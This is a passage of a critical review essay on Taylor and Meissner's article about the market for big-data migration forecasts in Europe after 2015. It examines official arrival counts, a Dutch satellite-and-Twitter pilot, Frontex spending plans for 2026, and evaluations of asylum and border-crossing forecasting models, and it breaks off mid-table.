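# "A Crisis of Opportunity": Linnet Taylor and Fran Meissner on the market for migration data

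## The article, its authors and its evidence

*A Crisis of Opportunity*, by Linnet Taylor and Fran Meissner (2020), is a human geography article about companies that, from about 2015, offered European authorities migration statistics and forecasts based on big data. Big data here means large, fast-growing digital records, such as phone locations, social media posts and satellite images, most of them collected for another purpose. Taylor and Meissner argue that the companies competed for this business by treating migration as a risk to destination countries, and that their products strengthened the restrictive policy that had created the demand.

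Taylor has a doctorate in development studies and was a professor of data governance at Tilburg University before moving to a chair in The Hague in September 2026. The International Institute of Social Studies announced the move in *Appointment of Professor Linnet Taylor as Chair in Global Digital Politics*. Meissner, an assistant professor at the University of Twente, studies how migration and data technology change cities. She did her doctoral work at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Religious and Ethnic Diversity.

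*Antipode*, subtitled "A Radical Journal of Geography", published Taylor and Meissner's article online on 22 October 2019 and in print in the first issue of 2020, on pages 270 to 290. In keeping with the journal's radical tone, Taylor and Meissner write openly as critics of European migration control.

Taylor and Meissner's argument has four steps. First, a crisis creates demand for data, as when governments and EU agencies facing the arrivals of 2015 wanted to know who was coming, by what route and in what numbers. Second, technology and consulting firms supply the data, sometimes by relabelling a product they already sell for another purpose. Third, to produce a number, a firm has to decide what counts as a migrant and what counts as a danger, and it has a commercial reason to adopt the customer's view of both, so it defines people on the move as a risk. Fourth, the product strengthens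 the policy that created the demand, because officials who own a system for spotting risky movement have another means of acting against movement and more reason to do so. They call the result a "self-reinforcing cycle of categorisation and control".

Any of these steps could fail while the others held. A firm can offer a forecast that nobody buys. An agency can buy a forecast and ignore it, or use it to order beds for a reception centre instead of sending the patrols the critics expected. So it helps to ask which step each piece of evidence supports.

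### The arrivals of 2015

UNHCR's *Over one million sea arrivals reach Europe in 2015* (2015) reports that 1,000,573 people had crossed the Mediterranean to Europe that year by 29 December, and that another 3,735 were missing, believed drowned. Half of those who crossed were Syrians and a fifth were Afghans, and more than 800,000 people took the short passage from Turkey to the Greek islands. Monthly crossings rose fortyfold, from about 5,500 people in January to more than 221,000 in October, and this pace probably overwhelmed the authorities as much as the total did.

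Other official bodies published different numbers for the same events because they counted different things. Frontex, the European Union's border and coast guard agency, counts detections at the border. For 2015, Frontex (2016) reported 1.82 million detections of illegal crossings, more than six times the record set the year before, and estimated that about one million people had made these crossings. There were more detections than people because many entered the EU on a Greek island, left it to travel north through the Western Balkans, and then crossed its external border a second time into Hungary or Croatia, where the guards counted them again.

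Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, counted 1,255,600 first-time asylum applicants in 2015, more than double the 2014 figure (*Asylum in the EU Member States*). Germany received 35% of them, though Hungary and Sweden received far more per inhabitant. The EU Agency for Asylum (EUAA), called the European Asylum Support Office (EASO) until 2022, helps member states run their asylum systems. It counted 1.35 million applications for 2015. Part of the gap probably comes from repeated applications, which the agency covers in *Data on applications for international protection* (2026) but Eurostat's count of first-time applicants leaves out.

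A politician in early 2016 could therefore cite an official source for one million, 1.26 million, 1.35 million or 1.82 million. None of these figures is wrong, but the largest, which best fitted a story of lost control, includes some people twice.

Numbers of this kind also come with a view of who is in danger. Migration as risk is the policy view that migrants are a danger to the receiving state rather than in danger themselves. *The gendered and racialized politics of risk analysis. The case of Frontex* (2019), a close reading of Frontex's report on 2015, found that the agency located risk mainly in "migratory pressure" and in crowds at the border. The agency illustrated this risk with 18 maps of the external borders, some with large arrows across them. But when Frontex announced the same report, it also described migrants as being in danger, writing that smugglers' overcrowded boats put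 their lives at risk and that its own crews had carried out a large share of the rescues. Taylor and Meissner's claim is about which of these views the data industry went on to build into its products.

Arrivals have since fallen a long way. 2015 remains the highest year in Eurostat's series for 2014 to 2025, according to The Brussels Times in *EU asylum figures reveal major contrasts in applications, approvals since 2015*. Eurostat now gives a lower figure for that year, 1,216,860, probably because the current series leaves out the United Kingdom. The 2025 figure was 669,400, down 27% in a year, according to Eurostat's *27% drop in first-time asylum applications in 2025* (2026). Border detections fell further, to almost 110,000 in the first ten months of 2026, according to preliminary figures in Frontex's *Irregular border crossings into the EU down 29%* (2026). Demand for forecasts need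 not have fallen with arrivals, because an agency that fears sudden shifts has reason to want warning even when totals are low. Over the same ten months, detections on the route from West Africa to the Canary Islands were down 13%, yet in October alone they were four times higher than a year earlier.

### How states counted migrants, and what the new sources added

Before 2015, official migration statistics came from censuses, sample surveys and administrative records such as residence permits, border registers and asylum files. The UN Secretary-General described the weaknesses of each in *Migration statistics* (2013). Most countries hold a census only once every ten years, and a census cannot reliably count people who have left. Household surveys can show why people moved, but they need large samples because migrants are a small share of most populations. Interviewers at a border meet so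 many travellers that they struggle to identify the few who are moving permanently.

Administrative records have a subtler fault, which is that they count paperwork rather than people. One person may receive two residence permits in a year, and one asylum application may cover a whole family. If a state deports the same man three times, it records three deportations. The double count in the Balkans was the same fault on a very large scale.

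Many countries also collected figures but did not pass them on for comparison. By the United Nations' count, 137 countries and areas had asked about birthplace or citizenship in the 2010 census round, but by December 2013 only 64 had supplied figures for their migrant population. Data on flows (arrivals and departures over a period) were scarcer. Outside the countries that report to Eurostat, at most 29 countries or areas had provided any given table on flows. The shortage that data firms later offered to fill was real, and statisticians had complained of it for years. But it came partly from a lack of staff, money and coordination between ministries, which phone records do not remedy.

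The new sources were attractive because, unlike a census, they grow continuously and analysts can read them within hours. People produce the data as they use a phone, post a message, pay for something or pass under a satellite. The records also begin long before a migrant reaches a border. An official statistic normally starts when a migrant meets an authority at a desk or checkpoint, but a phone record or tweet can come from Aleppo or Izmir. Taylor and Meissner accept that this lets researchers see movements much more accurately, sometimes in real time. One of their worries is that analysts can now label people as migrants while they are still in transit or only talking about leaving, whereas by convention the word was reserved for people who had crossed an international border.

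Two public bodies did much to promote these sources. The International Organization for Migration (IOM) is a United Nations body that assists governments and migrants. The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is the European Commission's in-house science service. In November 2017 they held a meeting of researchers, companies and officials at the JRC's site in Ispra, Italy. The IOM announced the meeting in *Experts Discuss Potential of Innovative Data Sources for Migration Analysis*. The organisers' stated aim was the modest one of finding uses of big data that would "complement and enrich traditional data on migration", in the words of the European Commission's *Big Data and Alternative Data Sources on Migration*.

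Sceptics doubted that new sources would fix the old faults. One reason, according to a paper summarised by the Joint Data Center of the World Bank and UNHCR, is that organisations with a stake in migration policy may count in whatever way supports their aims. A richer source does not prevent this, and may give them more ways of counting to choose from.

Four terms recur in Taylor and Meissner's argument. To illustrate them, suppose a Syrian woman is walking from Belgrade towards the Hungarian border with a phone in her pocket.

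*Datafication* means turning an activity into machine-readable data that others can act on. For example, as a person walks, her phone connects to one mast after another, and the operator records the times and places in a database.

A *proxy* is something measurable that stands in for what one wants to know. An analyst who wants to know how many people on a migration route intend to reach Germany, but cannot ask them, can instead count posts in Arabic that mention Germany. The count is only as good as the link between posting about Germany and intending to go there, and someone may mention Germany because her brother lives there.

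Her *data double* is the profile that someone assembles from such traces and uses to make decisions. Taylor and Meissner take the term from the sociologists Kevin Haggerty and Richard Ericson, who introduced it in 2000. In this example, the profile might describe an Arabic speaker who is moving north in a group and is interested in Germany. An official could send police to the crossing because of that profile without ever having met the woman. A data double can also represent a whole group.

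*Solutionism* is the writer Evgeny Morozov's word for building a technology first and then defining a problem to fit it. For example, a firm that owns software for measuring what customers write about a brand might look for another buyer and conclude that Europe needs social media analysis at its borders.

### What Taylor and Meissner gathered, and how far it reaches

The evidence comes from two consecutive research projects on big data in migration and humanitarian work. With help from a colleague, Aaron Martin, Taylor and Meissner drew on fieldwork, observation and around 200 formal and informal interviews from 2012 to 2019. The interviews took place at events of the "responsible data" movement, whose members want aid and development organisations to handle data more carefully, and while the researchers took part in advisory groups and public discussions. They also scanned the media over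 the same years. They examined one case in more depth, a Dutch pilot project that tried to infer the movements of Syrians from tweets and satellite images, because it was an early example of the market they describe.

This is a good way to learn how people in a young industry talk. The fieldwork began three years before the crisis, so the researchers already knew the field when migration became urgent. They were also present for conversations that leave little public record. In October 2015, the month when sea arrivals peaked, a senior Microsoft executive explained at a meeting on humanitarian data that the company was proposing that European police and government authorities use its software to analyse what Syrians at the Hungarian border were posting. The company would probably have been less frank in a press release. The episode is solid evidence that a very large firm saw an opportunity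 and made a pitch, but Taylor and Meissner report no contract, so it is unclear whether any police force accepted.

Taylor and Meissner describe their method in a single paragraph. They do not say how many of the 200 interviews were formal or informal, how many were with sellers, buyers or observers, or how they chose and analysed them. They directly quote only two people from the fieldwork, the Microsoft executive and the manager of the Dutch pilot at the national statistics office. The other industry and policy views come from published texts. They quote nobody from the consultancy that worked on the pilot, so the reader learns about its commercial motives mainly from its public partner. The places where the interviews happened may also skew the sample, since companies that sell quietly to border agencies have little reason to attend meetings about responsible data, though it is hard to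 tell how much this matters.

Interviews and observation cannot measure the size of the market for migration data or establish how often a sale changed a policy. Taylor and Meissner write that firms identified "huge commercial opportunities" after 2015, but they give no sum, number of vendors or list of contracts. Those would have to come from procurement records. To establish an effect on policy, a researcher would have to find dated decisions and compare what an agency did with and without a forecast. European governments had strong political reasons to tighten their borders after 2015 and might have done the same without a data industry. The interviews are therefore much more direct evidence of the demand for data and what firms offered than of whether the products made policy harsher.

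## How the arrivals of 2015 became a market for migration data

### Rival accounts of the crisis

Almost everyone agreed that Europe had a crisis in 2015, but Taylor and Meissner distinguish several views of what kind it was. Some states on the EU's eastern and southern borders saw a foreign policy crisis. They suspected hostile governments of "coercive engineered migration", Kelly Greenhill's term for creating or threatening a movement of people to put pressure on another state. In receiving states such as Greece, Germany and Sweden, it looked like a crisis of resources, because many residents opposed taking in large numbers of refugees while austerity policies were in force. UNHCR, the Red Cross and the IOM mostly saw a shortage of money and a logistical problem. For the migrants, the crisis was the danger of the journey.

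Each version calls for a different remedy. A government that thinks a neighbour is pushing people across its border needs diplomacy, a state short of housing needs money, and an aid agency needs boats, tents and donors. Better data would help a little with each of these problems without solving any. According to Taylor and Meissner, technology companies offered a simpler diagnosis, that the authorities lacked information. The companies claimed that better predictions would let the authorities work out migrants' routes and act long before anyone reached Europe.

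The evidence that this diagnosis came from the companies is thin. Taylor and Meissner cite a 2015 article by an independent business analyst, B. Polach, who saw "a great opportunity" for IBM, SAP and the big four accountancy firms to advise EU leaders. Polach was recommending these firms and did not speak for them. Taylor and Meissner's other source is a 2017 report by Marzia Rango of the IOM and Michele Vespe of the JRC, who both worked for public bodies. Microsoft's proposal of October 2015 is better evidence that a company was pushing the idea. But some officials seem to have reached the same view without needing a vendor to persuade them.

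### Demand from governments and international bodies

Taylor and Meissner trace the official demand to the Global Approach to Migration and Mobility, the EU's framework for dealing with other countries on migration. The EU adopted a first version in 2005, and the European Commission proposed a wider one in November 2011. In their view, the policy was meant to separate legitimate from illegitimate travellers. It failed to do so after the Arab Spring, and the attempt to predict migration with big data was one response. They quote three lines from 2011 to show that the policy had already linked risk with technology.

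All three lines come from the European Commission's *Communication on migration*, published on 4 May 2011, six months before the Global Approach. Taylor and Meissner cite this document in their references but attribute its words to the later policy. The Commission wrote that EU migration policy "follows a geographically comprehensive approach" to make clear that the policy was not concerned only with the regions then in the news. The other two lines are in a passage on border control, which the Commission wrote after more than 20,000 people had crossed from North Africa to Italy and Malta within a few months. It warned that a quiet stretch of border could quickly come under pressure, and called for a "risk-based approach" and "greater use of modern technology". Its example was Eurosur, a system through which national border authorities would exchange incident reports in real time. Exchanging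 such reports has little to do with analysing tweets or phone records.

The European Commission's *The Global Approach to Migration and Mobility* (2011) instead gave equal weight to legal migration, irregular migration and trafficking, the protection of refugees, and development. The Commission wanted the policy to be "migrant-centred" and wrote that migration governance "is not about 'flows', 'stocks' and 'routes', it is about people". Its "knowledge tools" were country profiles, studies, statistical reports and fact-finding missions, and it did not mention big data. But the Commission also argued that the EU could not offer more legal routes without effective border controls and returns, and it tied easier visas to agreements under which countries take back people the EU expels. It said it was building on the May communication, so the two documents belong to the same policy.

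The mix-up weakens the claim that the Global Approach created a demand for big data. Even so, the Commission was already treating the border as a matter of risk and technology in 2011. This counts against the view that data companies taught officials to see migrants as a risk. It fits better with the word "consolidation" in Taylor and Meissner's title, which implies only that the companies strengthened an existing view.

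One policymaker's remark suggests that some buyers expected little of the data. At a workshop on big data and migration, the policymaker listed gaps in official knowledge, including smuggling trends and forecasts, and said that even data with very wide error margins "would still be better than having no data at all". Taylor and Meissner date the remark to early 2017, but it probably comes from the workshop at Ispra, which the IOM says took place on 30 November that year.

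Whether the policymaker was right depends on the kind of error. If a forecast puts next month's arrivals at 10,000, give or take 5,000, an official can prepare for 15,000 and explain why. But if nobody knows the margin, or the method always misses people who do not use a particular platform, an official who relies on the forecast may send beds and staff to the wrong place, and might have been more careful without it. The IOM announced that workshop participants would discuss the bias that arises because phone and platform users do not represent everyone, as well as privacy and access to company-held data.

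The remark was good news for vendors because it suggested that even a prototype might find a customer. Taylor and Meissner take it as "clear signalling" that policymakers welcomed unfinished proposals from the private sector. Their reading goes somewhat further than the words they quote, which are about data quality and do not mention companies.

In June 2018 the Commission and the IOM launched the Big Data for Migration Alliance, a network for people working with the new sources. According to IOM's *Harnessing New Data Sources Responsibly For Effective Migration Policy*, the alliance's purpose was to use big data while dealing with problems of access, analysis, privacy and security. At the launch, researchers presented a way of "nowcasting" migration, which means estimating current numbers before official figures are ready. They took the number of Facebook users in an EU country whom the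 company's advertising platform classed as "expats" from another country, and corrected it for the probability that a migrant uses Facebook, which varies with age, gender, origin and destination. For example, if the platform showed 6,000 people in a group and 60% of that group used Facebook, the estimate would be 10,000. The first results broadly agreed with official statistics.

This method counts people who already live in the EU, so it is closer to a quick census than to border surveillance. The alliance also promised to use only anonymised data. That protects individuals, but it does not address Taylor and Meissner's main worry, which is that authorities will act against a group they do not understand. Police can still use an anonymous count to decide where to stop a crowd. The founders expected to find partners in business as well as in science and policy. Although a network looking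 for partners is not yet a paying customer, this gave companies a chance to get involved.

Two more documents from 2018 show the demand for migration data. In Taylor and Meissner's reading, the United Nations' Global Compact for Safe, Orderly and Regular Migration rests on the idea that analysing big data can reduce irregular migration. *More Than Numbers*, a report by the IOM and the consultancy McKinsey, describes how migration data could benefit both governments and migrants. Taylor and Meissner object that it treats migrants as a resource to be arranged for maximum productivity.

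That complaint may be fair, but the McKinsey report complicates the thesis, because treating migration as a resource is different from treating it as a danger. If companies adopt their customers' view of migration, a border agency will get a product about risk, while a labour ministry or an aid organisation may get something else. Companies have a commercial incentive to present migration as a risk only if the customers with money already see it that way.

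Taylor and Meissner write that the promise of fact-based commercial analysis found "fertile ground" in the aims of the Global Approach, the alliance and the compact. Polach and Microsoft were promoting such analysis in 2015, before the alliance and the compact existed. Those two therefore cannot have started official interest in it, though they may have sustained that interest and made it respectable.

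### Supply from humanitarian work

Companies could respond quickly in 2015 because much of the method already existed. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, researchers used mobile phone location records to track how the population moved. When thousands of phones stop connecting to masts in one city and start connecting to masts elsewhere, relief workers can estimate how many people went where. Other researchers used phone data in work on malaria and Ebola. Taylor and Meissner argue that these well-known studies drew aid organisations' attention to data held by companies. By 2015, people in the field were debating new tracking sensors, international standards for sharing data, and the use of social media to find out what people needed.

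So aid agencies and data companies already had links when the Syrian war escalated. There was also more data to analyse, because a higher proportion of the people leaving the countries of the Arab Spring used social media to keep in touch with their networks. The methods were also easy to reuse for other purposes. A map of a moving crowd can help a relief agency decide where to send water or a border force decide where to send guards.

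General-purpose software made it cheaper to enter the market, because a company could relabel what it already sold. Taylor and Meissner name Palantir's Gotham and Microsoft's Azure as services that can link satellite images, phone locations, videos and social media posts. They also point out that it was odd for some technology firms to be looking for ways to make very restrictive immigration policies work better, since such firms had usually pushed for more liberal ones.

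This explains well why firms were ready, but it does not show that humanitarian work led to any particular sale. Taylor and Meissner describe shared methods, meetings and contacts, but they do not follow a tool or a company from Haiti to a European border. They also report that European authorities became more interested after academic and policy researchers had shown that tracking was possible, so supply helped to create demand rather than only meeting demand created by the crisis.

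### The "Schmayekian" emergency

Taylor and Meissner call this situation a "Schmayekian emergency", a term they take from 2013 works by Philip Mirowski and Frank Pasquale. It combines the names of the political theorist Carl Schmitt and the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek. Schmitt held that the true test of state power is the ability to decide what counts as an emergency. Hayek held that only a free market can preserve a free society. In a Schmayekian emergency, the state declares a crisis and then lets the market help define what is normal and what is a threat, and companies that are already powerful profit. On this account, governments in 2015 treated the absence of unregistered migration as normal and the arrivals as a departure from it, and data firms offered to identify such departures for them. The paper compares this to the way Halliburton and the military contractors profited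 from the war in Iraq.

This argument has some merit, because migration has no natural normal level, so somebody has to choose the baseline above which a warning system raises an alarm. If a company chooses that baseline and keeps its method secret, the company has made a political decision that voters cannot easily examine.

The main argument works without Schmitt or Hayek. An agency under pressure wants information, and a company sells it and shapes the product to please the buyer. Contractors do this in many fields where nobody has declared an emergency. The theory also requires that part of the state's power to define a threat passes to the company, but Taylor and Meissner's own account suggests otherwise. They expect firms to choose whatever measure of risk best matches the policymakers' idea of it, and a firm that does this takes over little of the state's power. They could plausibly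 reply that officials' ideas are vague, so whoever turns them into software decides a great deal, but they would need to show this for a particular product.

Hayek is the worse fit of the two. He opposed central planning, and a public agency that buys forecasts to steer the movements of large populations is doing something rather like planning. Taylor and Meissner could drop the term and lose little except a vivid comparison.

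### Border spending in 2026

On 27 October 2026, the Commission proposed a large expansion of Frontex even though border detections were well down, which suggests that emergencies are not what drives this business. The agency's budget would rise from almost €6 billion to €11.8 billion for 2028 to 2034, according to The Brussels Times' *EU border control* (2026). That is about €1.7 billion a year, compared with around €900 million a year in the plans that EU auditors examined in 2021.

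Much of the money would pay for people. Frontex's uniformed force would grow to 30,000 officers, 17,000 of them in a reserve that member states could use until Frontex needed it. But the agency would also become a more important customer for technology. The Brussels Times' *EU proposes major Frontex overhaul with bigger force, expanded powers* (2026) reports that it would have wider powers to buy, lease and co-own equipment, and could buy equipment, including AI-enabled tools, jointly with member states. Frontex also influences what governments buy, through a "capability roadmap" that guides them in developing their own border assets, according to the civil liberties group Statewatch.

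Euronews' *EU adds €130 million to drone funding in border security push* (2026) reported extra money for drones at the start of October, just before the proposal. A few days earlier, the Commission had presented an action plan that would extend Eurosur to countries outside the EU, according to Monroy's *New action plan for more Frontex and "crisis response"* (2026).

The European Commission says that illegal crossings have more than halved in two years and that the return rate has risen above 30%. It still argues that a changing geopolitical and security environment is testing the borders and calls for a stronger response, according to InfoEUROPA's *La Comisión propone reforzar Frontex para una mayor protección de las fronteras* (2026). Magnus Brunner, the commissioner responsible for migration, wants Frontex to "spot risks early, before an event becomes a crisis", partly through a centre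 that would monitor public social media posts. The Brussels Times connects the proposed centre with a recent crisis at Ceuta, a Spanish territory in North Africa, which the Commission blamed on online disinformation.

In EDRi's *EU transforms Frontex into a high-tech deportation command centre* (2026), the Protect Not Surveil coalition argues that the plan would pass billions of euros of public money to surveillance, security and defence contractors. It also objects that Frontex would use member states' data to "predict" deportation needs and feed what it finds on social media into its risk analysis. The coalition points out that the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, banned similar monitoring by the EU's asylum agency in 2019.

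There are also doubts about whether Frontex can use the money well. In 2021 the European Court of Auditors found that the agency had not been effective enough in helping member states manage the external borders. The Brussels Times reports that three years later Frontex had still not carried out some of the auditors' recommendations.

Most of this spending belongs to a different market from the one Taylor and Meissner studied. Border guards use drones to see boats that are already at sea, while forecasts estimate how many people will come next month. A government can buy a drone without anyone redefining what a migrant is or turning tweets into a measure of intent. The surveillance market is also older, as the EU had been developing Eurosur since 2008. And because the €11.8 billion includes the cost of officers and returns, it is a poor guide to sales of any technology, let alone forecasts.

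The Commission's plans to predict deportations and monitor social media, and perhaps some of the AI-enabled tools, would use the kind of data Taylor and Meissner described, for roughly the purpose they feared. It is less clear how much of this work Frontex would buy from companies and how much it would do itself. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree to the proposal.

The two sides also attribute little of the expansion to data firms. Brunner told reporters that the member states had asked for it. Tineke Strik, a Green member of the European Parliament, accused the Commission of "pandering to populism and the far-right". When the coalition writes about contractors, it mainly describes them as the people who will be paid.

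## How data about people on the move is turned into a measure of risk

A computer can only count what somebody has defined in terms of the available data. An official worried about a sudden rise in arrivals has no such definition, so an analyst has to supply one. This step, called *formalisation*, means redefining a vague notion, such as "migrant" or "intent to move", so that a computer can measure it. Taylor and Meissner think a firm builds its customer's view of migration into the product at this step.

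### From an official's worry to a product

Suppose a ministry fears that many Syrians will soon set out for Germany. Within the limits of the available data, an analyst has to decide who counts as a possible migrant and what behaviour counts as setting out. With tweets, the proxy might be posts in Arabic that mention Germany. With phone records, anyone who travels in a group from one named town to another during a certain week might count as a possible migrant. The analyst then combines these proxies into a data double, in this case a crowd with an apparent destination and a likely date of departure. Finally, a designer puts the crowd on a dashboard and picks the level at which its colour changes from green to red, so the official sees the colour but not the proxies behind it.

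Every step involves a choice. Taylor and Meissner point out that a statistical office has to publish how it defines a migrant, while a firm can change the definition to suit the client and keep it secret.

A bad proxy also does more damage than an isolated mistake. The analyst cannot ask a Syrian woman what she meant by a word in her tweet, and software that misreads the word once will misread it the same way thousands of times. Collecting more tweets reduces random error but does not correct this systematic error.

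In October 2015, a Microsoft executive who described the company's proposal to European police said that, for analysis, a refugee camp was "essentially something you can treat as a prison". The executive said that people would eventually come out, and the aim then was to track them, know what they were doing and "prevent them from offending again".

According to Taylor and Meissner, the proposal defines risk as presence in a refugee camp together with an intent to move. It applies a system for following released prisoners to the camp's residents, who are observed through their posts and videos. Because living in a camp is not an offence, the outcome to prevent is travelling onward rather than reoffending.

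They also argue that Microsoft treated the camp as a prison to fit the capabilities of its software. The intended customers seem a better explanation, since Microsoft was pitching to police and government authorities, and police understand prisons. A relief agency could have used the same software to find people who had left a camp and had nowhere to sleep.

Taylor and Meissner contrast this approach with the *autonomy of migration*, the view that migrants make their own changing decisions, which policy and models cannot fully capture or control. A man at the Hungarian border may post on Monday that he is going to Germany, hear on Tuesday that the crossing has closed, and turn towards Croatia. Software that treats Monday's post as a settled plan will predict the wrong route. This objection is stronger against forecasts made months ahead than against systems that process new posts every hour.

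### The Dutch pilot

The article's main case is a project by Statistics Netherlands (CBS), the national statistics office, and the IT company CGI. Taylor and Meissner describe it as CGI's proposal to test whether Syrians' tweets about leaving in 2015 matched movements visible from space. The partners described a larger project that began differently. Van der Sangen and van Sandijk write in *Mapping migrant flows with satellites* (CBS, 2018) that the European Space Agency (ESA) invited bids at the end of 2016 for a study of whether satellites and other new sources could reveal migration flows sooner. CGI told CBS about the tender, they applied together in early 2017, and they started work that April with ESA funding.

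Taylor and Meissner leave out the European Space Agency (ESA), a public body that helped to create the market for migration data. They describe solutionism as a habit of technology firms, but ESA paid for a search for new uses of satellite data, and migration was one of them.

The partners studied three cases. For Syria, they asked in hindsight whether they could have anticipated the asylum flows earlier. In Niger, they followed recent movements. At Heumensoord, a reception centre near Nijmegen, they could check images and tweets against information they already had. A proxy needs this kind of check, but neither CBS nor ESA gave an error rate in its account of the project.

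CGI's analysts compared satellite images of the same place on different dates to see whether a camp or crossroads had grown. They linked the changes to tweets and Google data, and added official statistics and news reports. ESA's *Migration Radar 2.0*, titled with the project's official name, describes a plan to check the two main sources against each other. Analysts would use new settlements in the images to decide what to search for on social media, and use posts to decide where to point the satellite.

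The tweets were the weak part. A CBS collaborator told Taylor and Meissner that the team relied mainly on Twitter because its data were openly accessible. One member spoke Arabic and recruited other speakers from his own networks, but the team had no Syrians who could explain what a post meant in context and no translator for posts in Syria's other languages. The sample was therefore limited to people who wrote publicly on Twitter, in Arabic, about leaving. Even if their posts had correlated with movements on the ground, the team could have learned little from this about everyone else.

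CGI and CBS consulted Frontex, the IOM, EASO and SatCen (the EU's satellite centre), along with Dutch ministries, the immigration service and the police, about what the product should do. Taylor and Meissner write that the work "found an audience" in the first four, as if they had become interested afterwards. The consultation supports the thesis better than this account does, because possible customers helped decide what the partners would measure. The agreed requirements included better monitoring of movements that might lead to Europe, better forecasts, and filters for place, language, time and topic, but none concerned what people needed on the way.

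Taylor and Meissner's claim that the partners designed the system around migrants as "a political and security risk" is less clearly right. CGI's consultant, Bernd Burger, gave a more mundane reason for wanting early warning. In 2015 the authorities had to convert buildings and hire staff in a hurry, and when arrivals fell the government was left with long contracts and empty shelters. An official with this problem would use a forecast to decide how many beds to rent. The police and Frontex presumably had other uses in mind, and the same dashboard could have served all of these purposes.

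The *Big data for migration study*, a related ESA study completed in January 2019, fits the article's description better. Its consortium considered combining satellite images with phone records, social media and intelligence, including reports from human informants. The consortium wanted to identify areas for "security surveillance" and to monitor crossing points, camps and safe houses. The study also covered humanitarian aid and the reasons people leave.

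The Dutch partners and Taylor and Meissner give very different impressions of how the pilot ended. CBS called it a "successful feasibility study" in 2018, and its project leader, Bob van den Berg, said the partners were raising money for a demonstration version. In February 2019 he told Taylor and Meissner that the relevant information on social media was "too limited to use as a reliable source" on how refugee flows develop. Both statements can be true, because the partners had built a prototype dashboard, which is enough for a feasibility study even if its signals were wrong. His later verdict covered only social media, so the satellite data may have been more reliable.

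He said CBS stopped because it had little money of its own to invest and found no client or other funding. CGI wanted to continue because it hoped to develop a product it could sell to several customers. It described the idea much more boldly than van den Berg did, as a service that would spot groups, tents and boats from space, search social media for migrants' "sentiments", and predict movements.

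The article's main example of a market is a pilot product that apparently nobody bought. The pilot is good evidence of how a firm and a public body turn a worry into a measurement, and of how differently they behave when the measurement turns out to be poor, but it cannot show what happens once an agency relies on such a measurement.

### What a flagged tweet is worth

Some invented figures show why tweets make a poor measure of departures. Suppose 10,000 people are about to leave a region and 5% of them, or 500, tweet. The software correctly flags 60% of those 500, or 300 people. Another 200,000 people in the region tweet but are staying, and the software wrongly flags only 1% of them, or 2,000. As a result, 87% of the 2,300 flags are wrong, and the software has missed 9,700 of the 10,000 people who are leaving.

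These flags are useless to police who want to stop particular people, but they could still show whether departures are rising if the errors stayed constant. If departures doubled and nothing else changed, the number of flags would rise from 2,300 to 2,600, and a careful analyst might notice the increase.

But the errors are unlikely to stay constant. Suppose departures double to 20,000 while the share who tweet halves to 2.5%, perhaps because people have moved to private messages for fear of being watched. There are again 500 tweeters and 300 correct flags, so the signal does not change. Or suppose departures do not rise, but a news story gets more people talking about Germany and the rate of wrong flags goes from 1% to 2%. The total jumps to 4,300, and the dashboard wrongly shows a crisis.

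Satellite images could expose some of these failures, for instance if a camp kept growing while the number of tweets stayed flat. They would not help with people who travel by bus and sleep in rented rooms.

### Forecasting asylum applications

Taylor and Meissner claim more generally that big data "cannot offer greater certainty about who is on the move and why". Many buyers have the narrower question of how many people will apply for asylum next month, and the evidence on this is more favourable to the forecasters.

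The best-documented attempt is *Forecasting asylum-related migration flows with machine learning and data at scale* (2022), by Carammia, Iacus and Wilkin, researchers at EASO, the JRC and the University of Catania. They forecast asylum applications one to four weeks ahead, separately for each pairing of a country of origin with a country of asylum, such as Syria with Germany. They used news reports of events such as conflict and unrest, Google searches on topics such as passports or Germany, detections at the EU's border, and the share of asylum claims that each country accepts. For each forecast, the software used the previous 12 months of data and dropped any input that did not improve the forecast.

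The researchers then simulated weekly forecasts from April 2017 to September 2019, using only information that would have been available at the time. For Syrians in Germany, the average error was 7%, compared with 15.2% for ARIMA, a standard method that extrapolates from past applications alone. In one four-week test, they forecast 3,445 applications by Afghans across Europe, and the actual number was 3,424.

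These are good results, though the version of ARIMA that Carammia and colleagues used assumes that applications drift back towards a stable average. A tougher test would have been to compare the model with the simple guess that next month will look like this one. The model also did worst early in the test, when its data still included the sharp fall that followed the EU's deal with Turkey in March 2016. They write that it usually adapts to a change after a short delay, but a reception agency most needs a warning before the change.

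The study partly supports Taylor and Meissner on why people move. In early forecasts for Syrians in Germany, the useful inputs included Greece's acceptance rate and searches in Syria about Egypt. By the summer of 2018 others had replaced them, including searches about Lebanon and events in Turkey. An analyst can use such a list to look for explanations, but the list itself is not an explanation. The model forecasts registrations, which fall every Christmas because offices close, so it measures the asylum system's workload as well as people's movements.

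It is unclear how much the agency now relies on this work. In *Data Analysis and Research*, its current account of its research, the EUAA reports that it has developed the machine-learning system but still describes a model for analysis and, "if possible, prognosis" as an eventual goal. The agency shares much of its analysis only with officials, and the German policy institute SWP reported in a 2023 study that the agency withheld its forecasts on the grounds that they were unreliable.

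The EU's new asylum laws, the Pact on Migration and Asylum, have applied since 12 June 2026, and the EUAA (2026) is redesigning the reporting system that supplies its application figures. It warns that some series may not be comparable with earlier ones at first. This would be a problem for a model that learns from the previous 12 months.

### Forecasting border crossings

The Pact also requires the Commission to publish a yearly migration report with a projection for the year ahead. *Supporting Migration Policies with Forecasts* (Bosco, Minora and colleagues, 2025) describes and tests the model the JRC built for this purpose. The model forecasts a range for the number of illegal border crossings on each of five routes over 12 months. It is trained on Frontex's figures, so its forecasts, too, count detections rather than people.

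The model is a neural network, a program that researchers adjust until its outputs match past data. Its only inputs are the year, the month and an expert's judgement of how busy the route will be. The expert's scale runs from 0 for low numbers to 1 for very high ones, with cut-offs at one and two standard deviations of past figures for that month. To produce a range, the researchers run 100 versions of the network, discard the most extreme monthly results and recombine the rest at random into 10,000 artificial years. The range runs from the lowest yearly total to the highest.

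Bosco and colleagues tested the model on 32 periods of 12 months between February 2021 and August 2024. They had no expert judgements for those periods, so they simulated these judgements in three ways. The table shows in how many periods the actual number of crossings fell within the forecast range.

| Route | Half-year averages | Averages rounded to 0, 0.5 or 1 | Exact monthly values |
|---|---|---|---|
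| Western Mediterranean | 30 | 25 | 31 |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 28 | 31 | 32 |
| Central Mediterranean | 22 | 23 | 26 |
| West African | 20 | 19 | 23 |
| Western Balkan | 19 | 10 | 18 |

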